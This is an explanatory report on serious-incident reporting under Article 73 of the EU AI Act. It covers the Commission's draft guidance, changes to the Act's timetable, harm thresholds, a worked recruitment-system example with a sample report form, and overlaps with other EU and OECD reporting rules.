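# EU guidance on reporting serious AI incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act

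## Who must report a serious AI incident, to whom, and from when?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices and sets its most detailed product rules for systems it calls high-risk. Article 73 requires serious incidents involving those systems to be reported to a public authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice lists the duty's purposes as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

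An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, which include CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring, but Article 6(3) excludes Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Article 2(2) exempts cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, including Article 73.

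A general chatbot, however powerful or popular, is high-risk only if it falls into one of the two high-risk classes. If a chatbot outside those classes gives someone dangerous medical advice, Article 73 doesn't require a report. Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable general-purpose models.

The provider must report serious incidents. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider outside the EU has the same duty if it sells the system in the EU. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, bank or employer. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the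 deployer instead.

Reports normally go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products once they are on sale. The provider must report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, or to both authorities if it occurred in two member states.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms: a death or "serious harm to a person's health"; a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights"; or "serious harm to property or the environment". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that lawmakers did not change this definition when they revised the Act in July 2026. The Commission's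 draft guidance covers how broadly to read "indirectly" and "serious".

### From the incident to the Commission

*Article 73* of the AI Act sets different time limits for different harms.

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
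| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. Generally, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with less time allowed for more severe incidents. For a death, the provider needs only to suspect a causal link before it must report. A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, collective interests across several member states. Its inclusion among the deadlines is a little awkward because it is not one of the four harms.

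The start of the reporting period is also unclear. Under Article 73, the period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but the article does not specify when the deployer's awareness counts. On one reading, if a hospital using the system learns of an incident several days before telling the provider, those days count against the provider's 15.

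A provider that does not yet have all the information may submit an incomplete report and complete it later. Most providers will probably do this when they have only two days to report.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action, and the provider must cooperate with the authorities and, where relevant, with the notified body, the outside assessor that checked the system before sale. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, though Article 73 does not require it to wait for permission. Patching or retraining the system at once is a natural response to a dangerous fault, but it may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

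The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation, which can mean withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

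### The guidance that was due in August 2025

Much of the reporting duty needs interpretation, so Article 73(7) requires the Commission to issue dedicated guidance on it by 2 August 2025 and to assess that guidance regularly.

The Commission published draft guidance and a draft reporting template on 26 September 2025, about eight weeks late, and took comments on both until 7 November. It asked in particular for examples of how the new duty would interact with other reporting regimes. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to follow the consultation and to apply from 2 August 2026.

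The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026 in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, and there is no sign of an adopted text as of early December 2026, 16 months after the statutory deadline. Providers can plan with the draft, but the Commission can still change it.

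### Has the duty started?

When the Commission published the draft, it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, then changed the AI Act's timetable because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before most of the Act was due to apply.

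The Omnibus postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contains most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, the new start date is 2 December 2027. Annex I systems have until 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, with the other rules on monitoring products after sale, and the Omnibus does not change when that chapter applies. Read literally, Article 73 has therefore applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out what counts as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and does not apply yet.

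Latvijas Banka considers that the reporting duty starts on the later dates, together with the classification rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states more generally that the legal framework for high-risk systems has moved to 2027 or 2028.

*Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, from the regulation database Digital Policy Alert, supports the contrary reading. It lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable from 2 August 2026 to providers of systems under Annex I, Section A, and describes the Omnibus as having brought that requirement forward. There is a textual basis for this, even though the Omnibus was meant to delay obligations. The original Article 113 gave 2 August 2027 as the start date for Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to include Article 73. The new wording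 names only the three sections of Chapter III. If the old phrase delayed Article 73 for Annex I products, then without it the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that the general date still stands and that the Omnibus postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system. This supports the first step of the argument, though not necessarily the rest.

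The argument from Article 6 favours the later dates, but it is not conclusive. The Act's rule on older systems uses the term "high-risk AI systems" for products sold before Chapter III applies, so the term evidently has some meaning before then.

Other parts of the Omnibus point more clearly to the later dates. Under the Omnibus, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, including requirements that reflect Article 73. The European Parliament and Council set 2 August 2028 as the date for these requirements, and explained in recital 42 that they wanted to avoid a legal gap and stay aligned with the start of the high-risk rules. That aim would be strange if the reporting duty for comparable products had begun in 2026. Parliament and the Council also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance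 on monitoring plans under Article 72, which makes most sense if providers need those plans from December 2027.

The strongest reason, however, is the rule on older systems. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. For Annex III systems that date is 2 December 2027, so any such system on sale today falls under this rule. Even if Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, Article 111(2) appears to relieve the provider of the duty to report for now, so the two readings have nearly the same effect in practice.

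The dates may still differ for real-world trials. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems outside the laboratory before selling them, and Article 60(7) requires them to report serious incidents during these tests under Article 73. A system under test is not yet on the market, so it is unclear whether Article 111(2) covers its provider. Anyone running such a trial in 2026 or 2027 would be unwise to rely on the later dates.

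Article 111(2) also creates a lasting exemption, which matters more than the dispute over dates. If a company first sells a CV-sorting tool to private employers in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it never has to report serious incidents involving that tool under Article 73. Recital 39 of the Omnibus adds that a single unit on the market before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

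For everyone else, the reporting duty depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Routine updates that the provider planned for may well not qualify, so much high-risk AI could stay outside the reporting system for years.

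### Reports that go to the AI Office

The Omnibus also added Article 75(1a), which sends some reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, instead of to national authorities. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, presents this as part of a wider centralisation of enforcement.

The first group covers systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. As exceptions, national authorities remain responsible for AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second group covers AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In both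 groups, the new rule matters for Article 73 only if the system is also high-risk.

A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office, while a competitor that builds an equivalent tool on a model licensed from someone else reports them to the national authority.

Both routes have the same deadlines and duty to investigate, but they differ in which country's authority is informed. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a tool from a provider in Ireland causes harm in Spain, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not require it to inform the Spanish authority, which would have received the report directly under the ordinary rule.

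### What a failure to report can cost

Article 99(4) of the Act lists provisions whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and Article 73 is not on the list. In 2026 lawmakers added an entry for certain duties along the supply chain, but did not add Article 73.

National law should still penalise a provider that fails to report, because Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, but the Act sets no common ceiling for that fine. Providers must also run a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents. Article 99(4) covers that obligation, so a provider with no procedures at all risks the €15 million fine. It is less clear whether a provider that has good procedures but doesn't report a particular incident does too. Article 99(4) also covers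 deployers' obligations under Article 26, so a hospital that deploys an AI system and fails to tell the provider about an incident risks the fine more directly than a provider that fails to tell the authority.

The new Article 75c(4)(a) closes this gap for systems under the AI Office by allowing fines at the Article 99(4) level for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". If both makers of the recruitment tool hide the same kind of incident, the one that built its own model faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, while its competitor faces whatever penalties the member state concerned has enacted. For small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, small mid-caps, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. Orrick describes small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million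 or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

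## How does the draft guidance decide whether an event must be reported?

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a provider must report an event if it was an incident or malfunction, it caused harm, and the harm was of a listed kind and serious enough. Whether the event is also a widespread infringement affects only the deadline. The guidance is meant to clarify the Act's definition of a serious incident. Industry has complained that many terms in that definition are vague or undefined, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

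### Incident and cause

The Act does not define "incident". The Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation. The Commission first reads the Act as implying that a malfunction is not an incident, but then tells providers not to treat the distinction as strict. The distinction matters little because either is enough to pass this test. The examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, so almost any fault passes.

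The draft guidance is less clear about harm from a system that works as planned. If a provider deliberately designs a credit-scoring system to mark down certain neighbourhoods, the harm is planned and the system performs as documented. Yet the Commission lists credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods as a reportable breach, without specifying whether the exclusion is intended. Providers shouldn't rely on this gap to avoid reporting, because it would be perverse to require reports of accidental discrimination but not of deliberate discrimination.

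An event counts as a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. This only has to be probable, not certain. Indirect effects count too. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image wrongly and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed the automated check. An event can therefore count as a cause even when a human decision comes between the system and the harm.

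An event must be reported only if the system was being used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. The Commission excludes harm from wrong, unexpected use or from unexpected user errors. *Article 3*, which contains the Act's official definitions, defines the intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A doctor who trusts a wrong "low risk" score makes a predictable mistake, and the Commission counts a similar case as indirect harm. A user's carelessness alone probably doesn't free the provider from reporting.

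The medical examples are odd choices, however, because diagnostic software is usually a medical device, and Article 73 requires providers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### How serious the harm must be

**Health.** A death always qualifies. For other harm to health, the Commission adapts a list from a later revision of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), which national regulators wrote for the medical-device rules. The list includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a new or longer hospital stay, chronic disease, and harm to a foetus. It also includes treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment, and psychological disease serious enough to impair significant life activities.

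The threshold for harm is fairly low, since a broken wrist would probably qualify as a temporary impairment. But near misses don't have to be reported. The medical-device rules also cover incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, while the AI Act covers only those that lead to it. If a system for ranking emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue and a dispatcher corrects the error in time, the provider does not have to report it.

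**Critical infrastructure.** A disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of a serious disruption include an imminent threat to life and the destruction of key infrastructure, but also "disruption in social and economic activities", which could describe almost any outage. Irreversibility therefore does most of the filtering. Signs of it include:

- damage that requires rebuilding, or the loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available
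- contamination of water, soil or air
- loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore
- permanent loss of a rail junction or power substation that would take years to replace
- loss of a satellite

A day-long nationwide power cut that leaves no lasting damage is not a serious incident on this ground, but it could qualify on another if someone died. A provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report within the two-day deadline.

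**Fundamental rights.** The Commission wants breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights to be reported only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", although the Act does not use the word "serious" for these breaches. The Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission's examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people by name or neighbourhood, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds. The draft guidance does not say how many people must be affected for the scale to count as large.

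This reading is open to challenge. Lawmakers wrote "serious" into the other three categories but not this one, so they may have wanted providers to report every such breach. The Commission argues that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The practical argument is good, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the Court rejected the large-scale test, providers that had followed it would have reported too few incidents.

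The test also fits badly with one of the Commission's own examples. To illustrate indirect harm, the Commission describes a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks a person as unreliable, so that the person is refused a loan. One refusal is hardly large-scale, and an unintentional error about someone's finances is not obviously a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission may have meant the example to illustrate only causation, but it doesn't say so. It also doesn't explain when separate errors add up to one large-scale breach. If ten banks each noticed a few strange refusals, only the provider could see the pattern.

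**Damage to property** is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price (€10,000 for a machine bought for €200,000), but it is not decisive. The Commission also considers cultural or historical significance, effects on people's livelihoods, whether the damage is permanent, and any knock-on damage.

A percentage threshold works poorly for things that are very cheap or were bought long ago. A ruined €30 toy meets both parts of the test, although a general footnote on scale and monetary value presumably excludes it. For a house bought 50 years ago, 5% of the purchase price may be trivial.

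**Environment.** The Commission takes its factors for judging environmental harm from the EU's Environmental Crime Directive: the original condition of the environment, and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. It gives contamination and disruption of ecosystems as examples but doesn't specify quantities.

### When the limit drops to two days

The Commission clears up one oddity in Article 73. A widespread infringement triggers the two-day limit only if it is also a serious incident.

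The Act describes two situations. In the first, a breach harms or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states. These cannot include the state where the breach originated or took place, the state where the provider is based or, if the deployer committed the breach, the state where the deployer is based. In the second, the same operator commits breaches with common features at the same time in at least three member states. The Act has neither "and" nor "or" between the two descriptions.

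*Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a consumer-protection law with a very similar definition, has "or" between the two situations. Lawmakers probably meant the same in the AI Act, in which case either situation would be enough. The Commission reproduces the AI Act's definition twice in the draft without saying whether both situations are required.

A collective interest is one that a group shares, such as environmental protection, public health or the functioning of democratic institutions.

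### Three 24-hour limits

The Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider "immediately", which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's duties, including reporting and investigating the incident. The provider must respond to the authorities within a reasonable time and no later than 24 hours.

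An employer that writes to a provider on Friday evening and gets no answer could become responsible by Saturday evening for investigating the system, probably without access to its training data or code. The Commission does not say whether an automatic reply counts as an answer.

### Changes that could destroy evidence

The European Commission says the AI Act's duty to inform the authorities before altering a system covers "any change" that could harm their assessment. This seems to include urgent repairs as well as investigative work.

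Three kinds of change point towards an alteration:

- software updates, hardware replacements or new settings in a component directly involved in the incident
- changes that make data unavailable, such as overwriting training data or turning off monitoring tools
- changes that make it harder to reconstruct events, such as editing logs, sensor data or the decision-making algorithm

Retraining a faulty model would almost certainly count. It is less clear whether it would if the provider first saved an exact copy of the old version with its logs. A careful provider would save the copy and inform the authorities anyway.

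### A recruitment system in three countries

Suppose a Belgian company first sells a CV-sorting system in January 2028, after the high-risk rules start to apply to such systems. It runs the system on servers in Belgium and licenses the underlying model from another firm, so its reports go to national authorities. A Dutch retailer uses the system to hire staff in Spain, Italy and Poland. After an update on 14 February, the system rejects nearly all applicants from one ethnic minority, about 3,000 people in three weeks.

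The system behaved unexpectedly, so there is an incident. Many of these applicants would have reached a recruiter without the fault, and the retailer was using the system as intended, so this meets the causation test. Excluding candidates by ethnicity is one of the Commission's examples of a reportable rights breach, and 3,000 rejections in three countries should be large enough in scale to count. On the facts so far, the provider has at most 15 days to report.

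But the rejected applicants share an interest in equal treatment and live in three member states other than Belgium and the Netherlands, so the event fits the first kind of widespread infringement. It also fits the second, because the same system is doing the same thing in three countries at once. The limit is therefore two days however one reads the definition. If the retailer were hiring only in Spain and Italy, the event would fit only the first kind, and whether the limit was two or 15 days would depend on whether one reads the missing "or" into the definition.

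The draft has no rule for counting days. The Medical Device Coordination Group uses the EU's general rules, under which the day of awareness is day 0 and weekends count. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day, and any time limit of two days or more must include at least two working days. The dates below use this method.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
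| Monday 21 February | One rejected applicant complains to the provider |
| Monday 6 March, 15:00 | The retailer confirms the pattern |
| Tuesday 7 March, 11:00 | The retailer tells the provider, then the authorities |
| Wednesday 8 March, 11:00 | The retailer takes over if the provider has not answered |
| Thursday 9 March | The provider's two-day limit ends |
| Wednesday 22 March | A 15-day limit would have ended |

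If the provider does not respond, the retailer would have only 13 hours to report after it takes over. It has known about the incident since 6 March, so its own two-day limit would end at midnight on 8 March. The two 24-hour periods can use up nearly all the time the Act allows.

The provider will want to reverse the update at once, but it must inform the authorities first because the reversal changes the component at fault. A short message on 7 March would be enough. The retailer can stop using the system immediately, because doing so does not alter the system.

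### What goes in the first report

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is the draft template for high-risk systems. It has space for only one receiving authority, so the Belgian provider would presumably send separate forms to Spain, Italy and Poland. The form for Spain might look like this.

| Field | Entry on 9 March |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Receiving authority and its reference number | Spanish authority; number blank until assigned |
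| 1.2(a) Submission date | 2028-03-09 |
| 1.2(b) Start and end of the incident | 2028-02-14 to 2028-03-07 |
| 1.2(c) Date and time of detection | 2028-03-06, by the retailer |
| 1.2(d) "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability" | 2028-03-07 |
| 1.2(e) Type: initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, final (reportable) or final (non-reportable) | Initial |
| 1.2(f) Expected date of next report | 2028-03-22, the provider's own estimate |
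| 1.2(g) Class of incident | Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |
| 1.3.1 Who is submitting the report | Provider |
| 1.3.2 to 1.3.4 Contact details of the provider, its authorised representative and any other submitter | Provider's details only |
| 1.3.5 Reports under other laws | None so far |
| 2.1 EU database registration number | The system's number |
| 2.2 Name, description and purpose; model, catalogue, serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions | Name, CV sorting, and the software version of 14 February; hardware details blank |
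| 3.1 What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause | Rejections by ethnicity after an update; exact cause unknown |
| 3.2(a) Estimated number of users affected | About 3,000 applicants in three countries |
| 3.2(b) Who was operating the system | Professional user |
| 3.2(c) Remedial action since the incident | Retailer has stopped using the system |
| 3.3 Contact details of the initial reporter | Retailer's head of recruitment |
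| 4.1 Preliminary findings, first corrective steps and planned investigations | Update suspected and reversed after notice to the authorities; comparison of old and new versions planned |
| 4.2(a) and (b) Root cause, or why the incident was not reportable after all | Blank until the final report |
| 4.2(c) Whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment, and whether it is still adequate | Not yet reviewed; investigation continuing |
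| 5 General comments | Widespread infringement; Italy and Poland also informed |

The sender affirms that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge. A closing disclaimer states that sending the form is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. This disclaimer and the option to close a case later as non-reportable should make providers less nervous about reporting early.

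The form still needs work. It has no box for a widespread infringement, although that is why this report is due within two days. It has a box for "all other reportable incidents", a category that does not exist in the Act. The field for "users affected" makes little sense for rejected applicants, who never used the system. The form also has fields for batch and firmware numbers but none for the underlying AI model. Identifying the model would help authorities spot several products failing for the same reason.

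Three national authorities are involved, so coordination matters, but the draft's section on how the Commission would alert other authorities is only a one-line note. The draft also has bracketed dots where further examples of environmental harm, alterations, cooperation and unreachable providers would go, and the passage on when to involve the outside assessor breaks off after a colon. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* invited suggestions for all of these except the alert system.

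### When does a provider "become aware"?

Every date in the example depends on this phrase, which neither the Act nor the draft defines. The questionnaire doesn't cover it either. The draft is also inconsistent about whose awareness starts the two-day limit. One paragraph refers to the "provider/deployer" and another to the provider alone. If the retailer's awareness counts, the Belgian company's report is due on 8 March, not 9 March.

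Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, the reporting period for medical devices starts when any employee or representative first receives information about a potentially serious incident, even if the manufacturer has not investigated it. This includes contractors that handle complaints. Under the same rule, the period for the recruitment system could start with the single complaint of 21 February. The report would then have been due on 23 February, before anyone had noticed a pattern.

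The Group makes an exception for a manufacturer that first decides an incident is not reportable and later receives information showing that it is. The reporting period then starts on the later date, the "awareness date of reportability". Field 1.2(d) of the AI template takes its name from this rule, including the word "manufacturer", but the draft guidance omits the rule.

If the Commission adopted it, the Belgian provider's reporting period would start on 7 March, as long as the provider had assessed the February complaint and found no serious incident. A provider that had left the complaint unread would have a much weaker case for the later date.

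## How does the draft fit with other reporting rules, and what did respondents want changed?

One AI failure can trigger several EU reporting duties. Suppose an AI system that balances an electricity grid makes a bad decision and wrecks a substation. The grid operator may have to report this separately to a cybersecurity team and to the authority for critical infrastructure. The company that supplied the system may also have to report it to a market surveillance authority under Article 73.

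The AI Act limits this overlap in two ways. Article 73(9) covers Annex III systems whose providers already have "equivalent" reporting duties under another EU law. Article 73(10) covers AI systems that are medical devices or their safety components. In both cases the provider reports only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights under the Act, and the other law deals with deaths, injuries and damage. The division makes sense because an energy regulator already receives reports of blackouts but probably has no procedure for reports of discrimination.

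### Infrastructure

The Act doesn't define "equivalent", so the European Commission had to propose which laws qualify. For infrastructure, it names two directives. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive gives operators of essential services 24 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services or could do so. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after the notification.

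Both directives apply to the infrastructure sectors in Annex III, such as electricity, water and road traffic. The Commission concludes that, under the AI Act, providers of AI for these sectors need to report only violations of fundamental rights. One of its examples is a system that decides whose electricity to cut when supply runs short, uses a stand-in for household income, and keeps cutting off low-income areas. The provider must report that as discrimination, while an ordinary blackout would be reported to the other authorities.

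The directives are not always a good substitute. For example, an AI system might show a green light to two crossing streets for ten seconds, causing a cyclist's death while traffic elsewhere runs normally. The CER Directive covers disruptions to services, and here there is hardly any. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, which may or may not include a bad decision by a working system. Under the Commission's approach, it is unclear whether anyone would have to report the death.

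### A contradiction in the draft

Paragraphs 17 and 18 of the draft suggest the opposite. Under paragraph 17, a severe operational disruption that a provider has reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. Paragraph 18 applies the same rule when a provider learns that someone else, such as a customer, has made the NIS2 report. Yet under paragraphs 57 and 60, only rights violations remain reportable for infrastructure systems. It is therefore unclear whether the provider must report the wrecked substation within two days or not at all.

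The passages can be reconciled, because an event can be a serious incident that no one has to report. But on that reading, paragraphs 17 and 18 would have almost no effect for these systems.

The wording of Article 73(9) gives a better answer. The exception applies to systems sold or put into service by "providers that are subject to" equivalent duties, whereas the Commission's paraphrase refers to AI systems that are subject to those duties. The difference matters because the company that makes an infrastructure system is often not the one that runs the infrastructure. The table assumes that the substation will take years to replace and that the CER and NIS2 duties count as equivalent.

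| Provider of the grid system | Article 73(9) | Paragraphs 17 and 18 | Paragraphs 57 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software firm with no CER or NIS2 duties | Report within 2 days | Serious incident | No report |
| The grid operator, which built the system itself | No report | Serious incident | No report |

In the software firm's case, paragraph 18 is therefore consistent with the Act, but paragraphs 57 and 60 are not. For the operator that built its own system, paragraphs 57 and 60 are right and paragraph 17 is misleading.

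The structure of the Act also supports the narrower exception. Article 73 sets its shortest deadline for disruptions of critical infrastructure, but under the Commission's broad version of the exception, that deadline would almost never apply to the AI systems most likely to cause such disruptions. The directives also bind particular organisations rather than whole sectors. Member states designate critical entities one by one, and NIS2 leaves out most small firms.

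The drawback of the narrower exception is that two companies report the same event, but they have different information about it. The operator knows which homes lost power, and the software firm knows why the model failed and which other grids use it. Until the Commission resolves the contradiction, a software firm in this position should plan to report within two days.

### Banks, insurers and medical devices

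For finance, the Commission relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which financial firms report major IT incidents. The Commission applies the exception to credit scoring and to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. In one example, an insurer's tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums for people with certain hereditary conditions. The provider would still have to report this as a breach of privacy and equality rights.

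Paragraph 61 is poorly drafted. It applies to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", but an AI system cannot be a financial entity. It is also unclear, again, who the provider is, because DORA binds the bank that uses a scoring tool and not necessarily the firm that sold it. This matters less than it does for infrastructure, because a credit-scoring system rarely causes death or physical destruction. Most of the serious harm it can do is a breach of rights, which must be reported either way.

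The medical-device exception is clearer because it depends on the product and not on the provider's other duties. The Commission left its example blank, but a likely case is a skin-cancer detector that misses far more tumours on dark skin. The manufacturer would report the missed cancers under the medical-device rules and the unequal treatment under the AI Act. Each member state chooses which authority receives the AI Act report, and it need not be the one that handles medical devices.

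### What the Commission postponed

The Commission promises to explain later how Article 73 interacts with the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2. Including NIS2 is strange, since the Commission gave a firm answer on it four paragraphs earlier.

The draft also postpones the question of overlapping reporting duties for products in Section A of Annex I other than medical devices, such as lifts and toys. Their makers may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the product law. Article 73(9) does not prevent this because it covers only Annex III systems.

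The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, is now the most pressing of these. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. If an attacker uses a flaw in a CV-sorting tool to make it reject women, the manufacturer could have to report under both the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 73.

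But the manufacturer files only once, on a single platform. The cybersecurity team in its home country receives the notification and normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The draft guidance has no similar arrangement for an AI incident in several countries.

### The OECD's definitions

The Commission wants to align AI Act reporting "wherever possible" with the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. A *serious AI incident* involves graver harm. An *AI hazard* is an event that could have led to harm.

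The OECD uses these definitions in its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from press reports, and in its common reporting framework of February 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the framework as an intended global benchmark. Its 29 criteria cover topics such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, and the system's data, model and task.

The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is close to Article 3(49), but broader in several places.

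| | OECD | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | Incident or malfunction of an AI system |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person or groups | Death, or serious harm to a person |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | The same |
| Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Breach of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights |
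| Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |
| Harm that could have happened | Separate category, "AI hazard" | Not covered |

The gap on labour and intellectual property is smaller than it looks, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects fair working conditions and intellectual property. The OECD and the AI Act do differ on harm to communities. If an AI system damaged trust between two ethnic groups in a town without injuring anyone or breaching anyone's rights, the damage could be a serious incident under the OECD's definition but not under the AI Act.

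The Commission cannot change the Act's definition through guidance, so it could align it with the OECD's only in the details. It did little of this, and borrowed instead from the medical-device rules for the health threshold and at least part of the reporting form. On fundamental rights it moved away from the OECD, which requires a breach to be serious but does not require it to be large in scale. If a facial recognition system leads police to arrest the wrong person, who then spends a month in jail, the OECD's definition probably covers it, but the provider might not have to report it under the Commission's large-scale test.

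There are few foreign rules to align with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) used the OECD's definition of a serious incident to look for reporting rules. Of 105 records on the subject, 27 were provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 78 were confirmed absences of such provisions. Australia had 45 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance, but only two on incident reporting.

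### The consultation and double reporting

The European Commission asked companies, researchers, civil society and public authorities 38 questions. For each of five laws (the CER Directive, DORA, the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act), it asked whether the reporting duty was "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent to Article 73. The Commission's draft gives its own answers for the CER Directive, NIS2 and DORA, but these are evidently provisional.

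Respondents usually had 500 characters to explain why they disagreed with an example. *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) gives a longer version of the answers from the AI Accountability Lab, an academic group, because of the "extremely short character limit".

The AI Office promised to publish a summary of the results, based on aggregated data and without quoting anyone. As of early December 2026, neither a summary nor a revised draft appeared to have been published.

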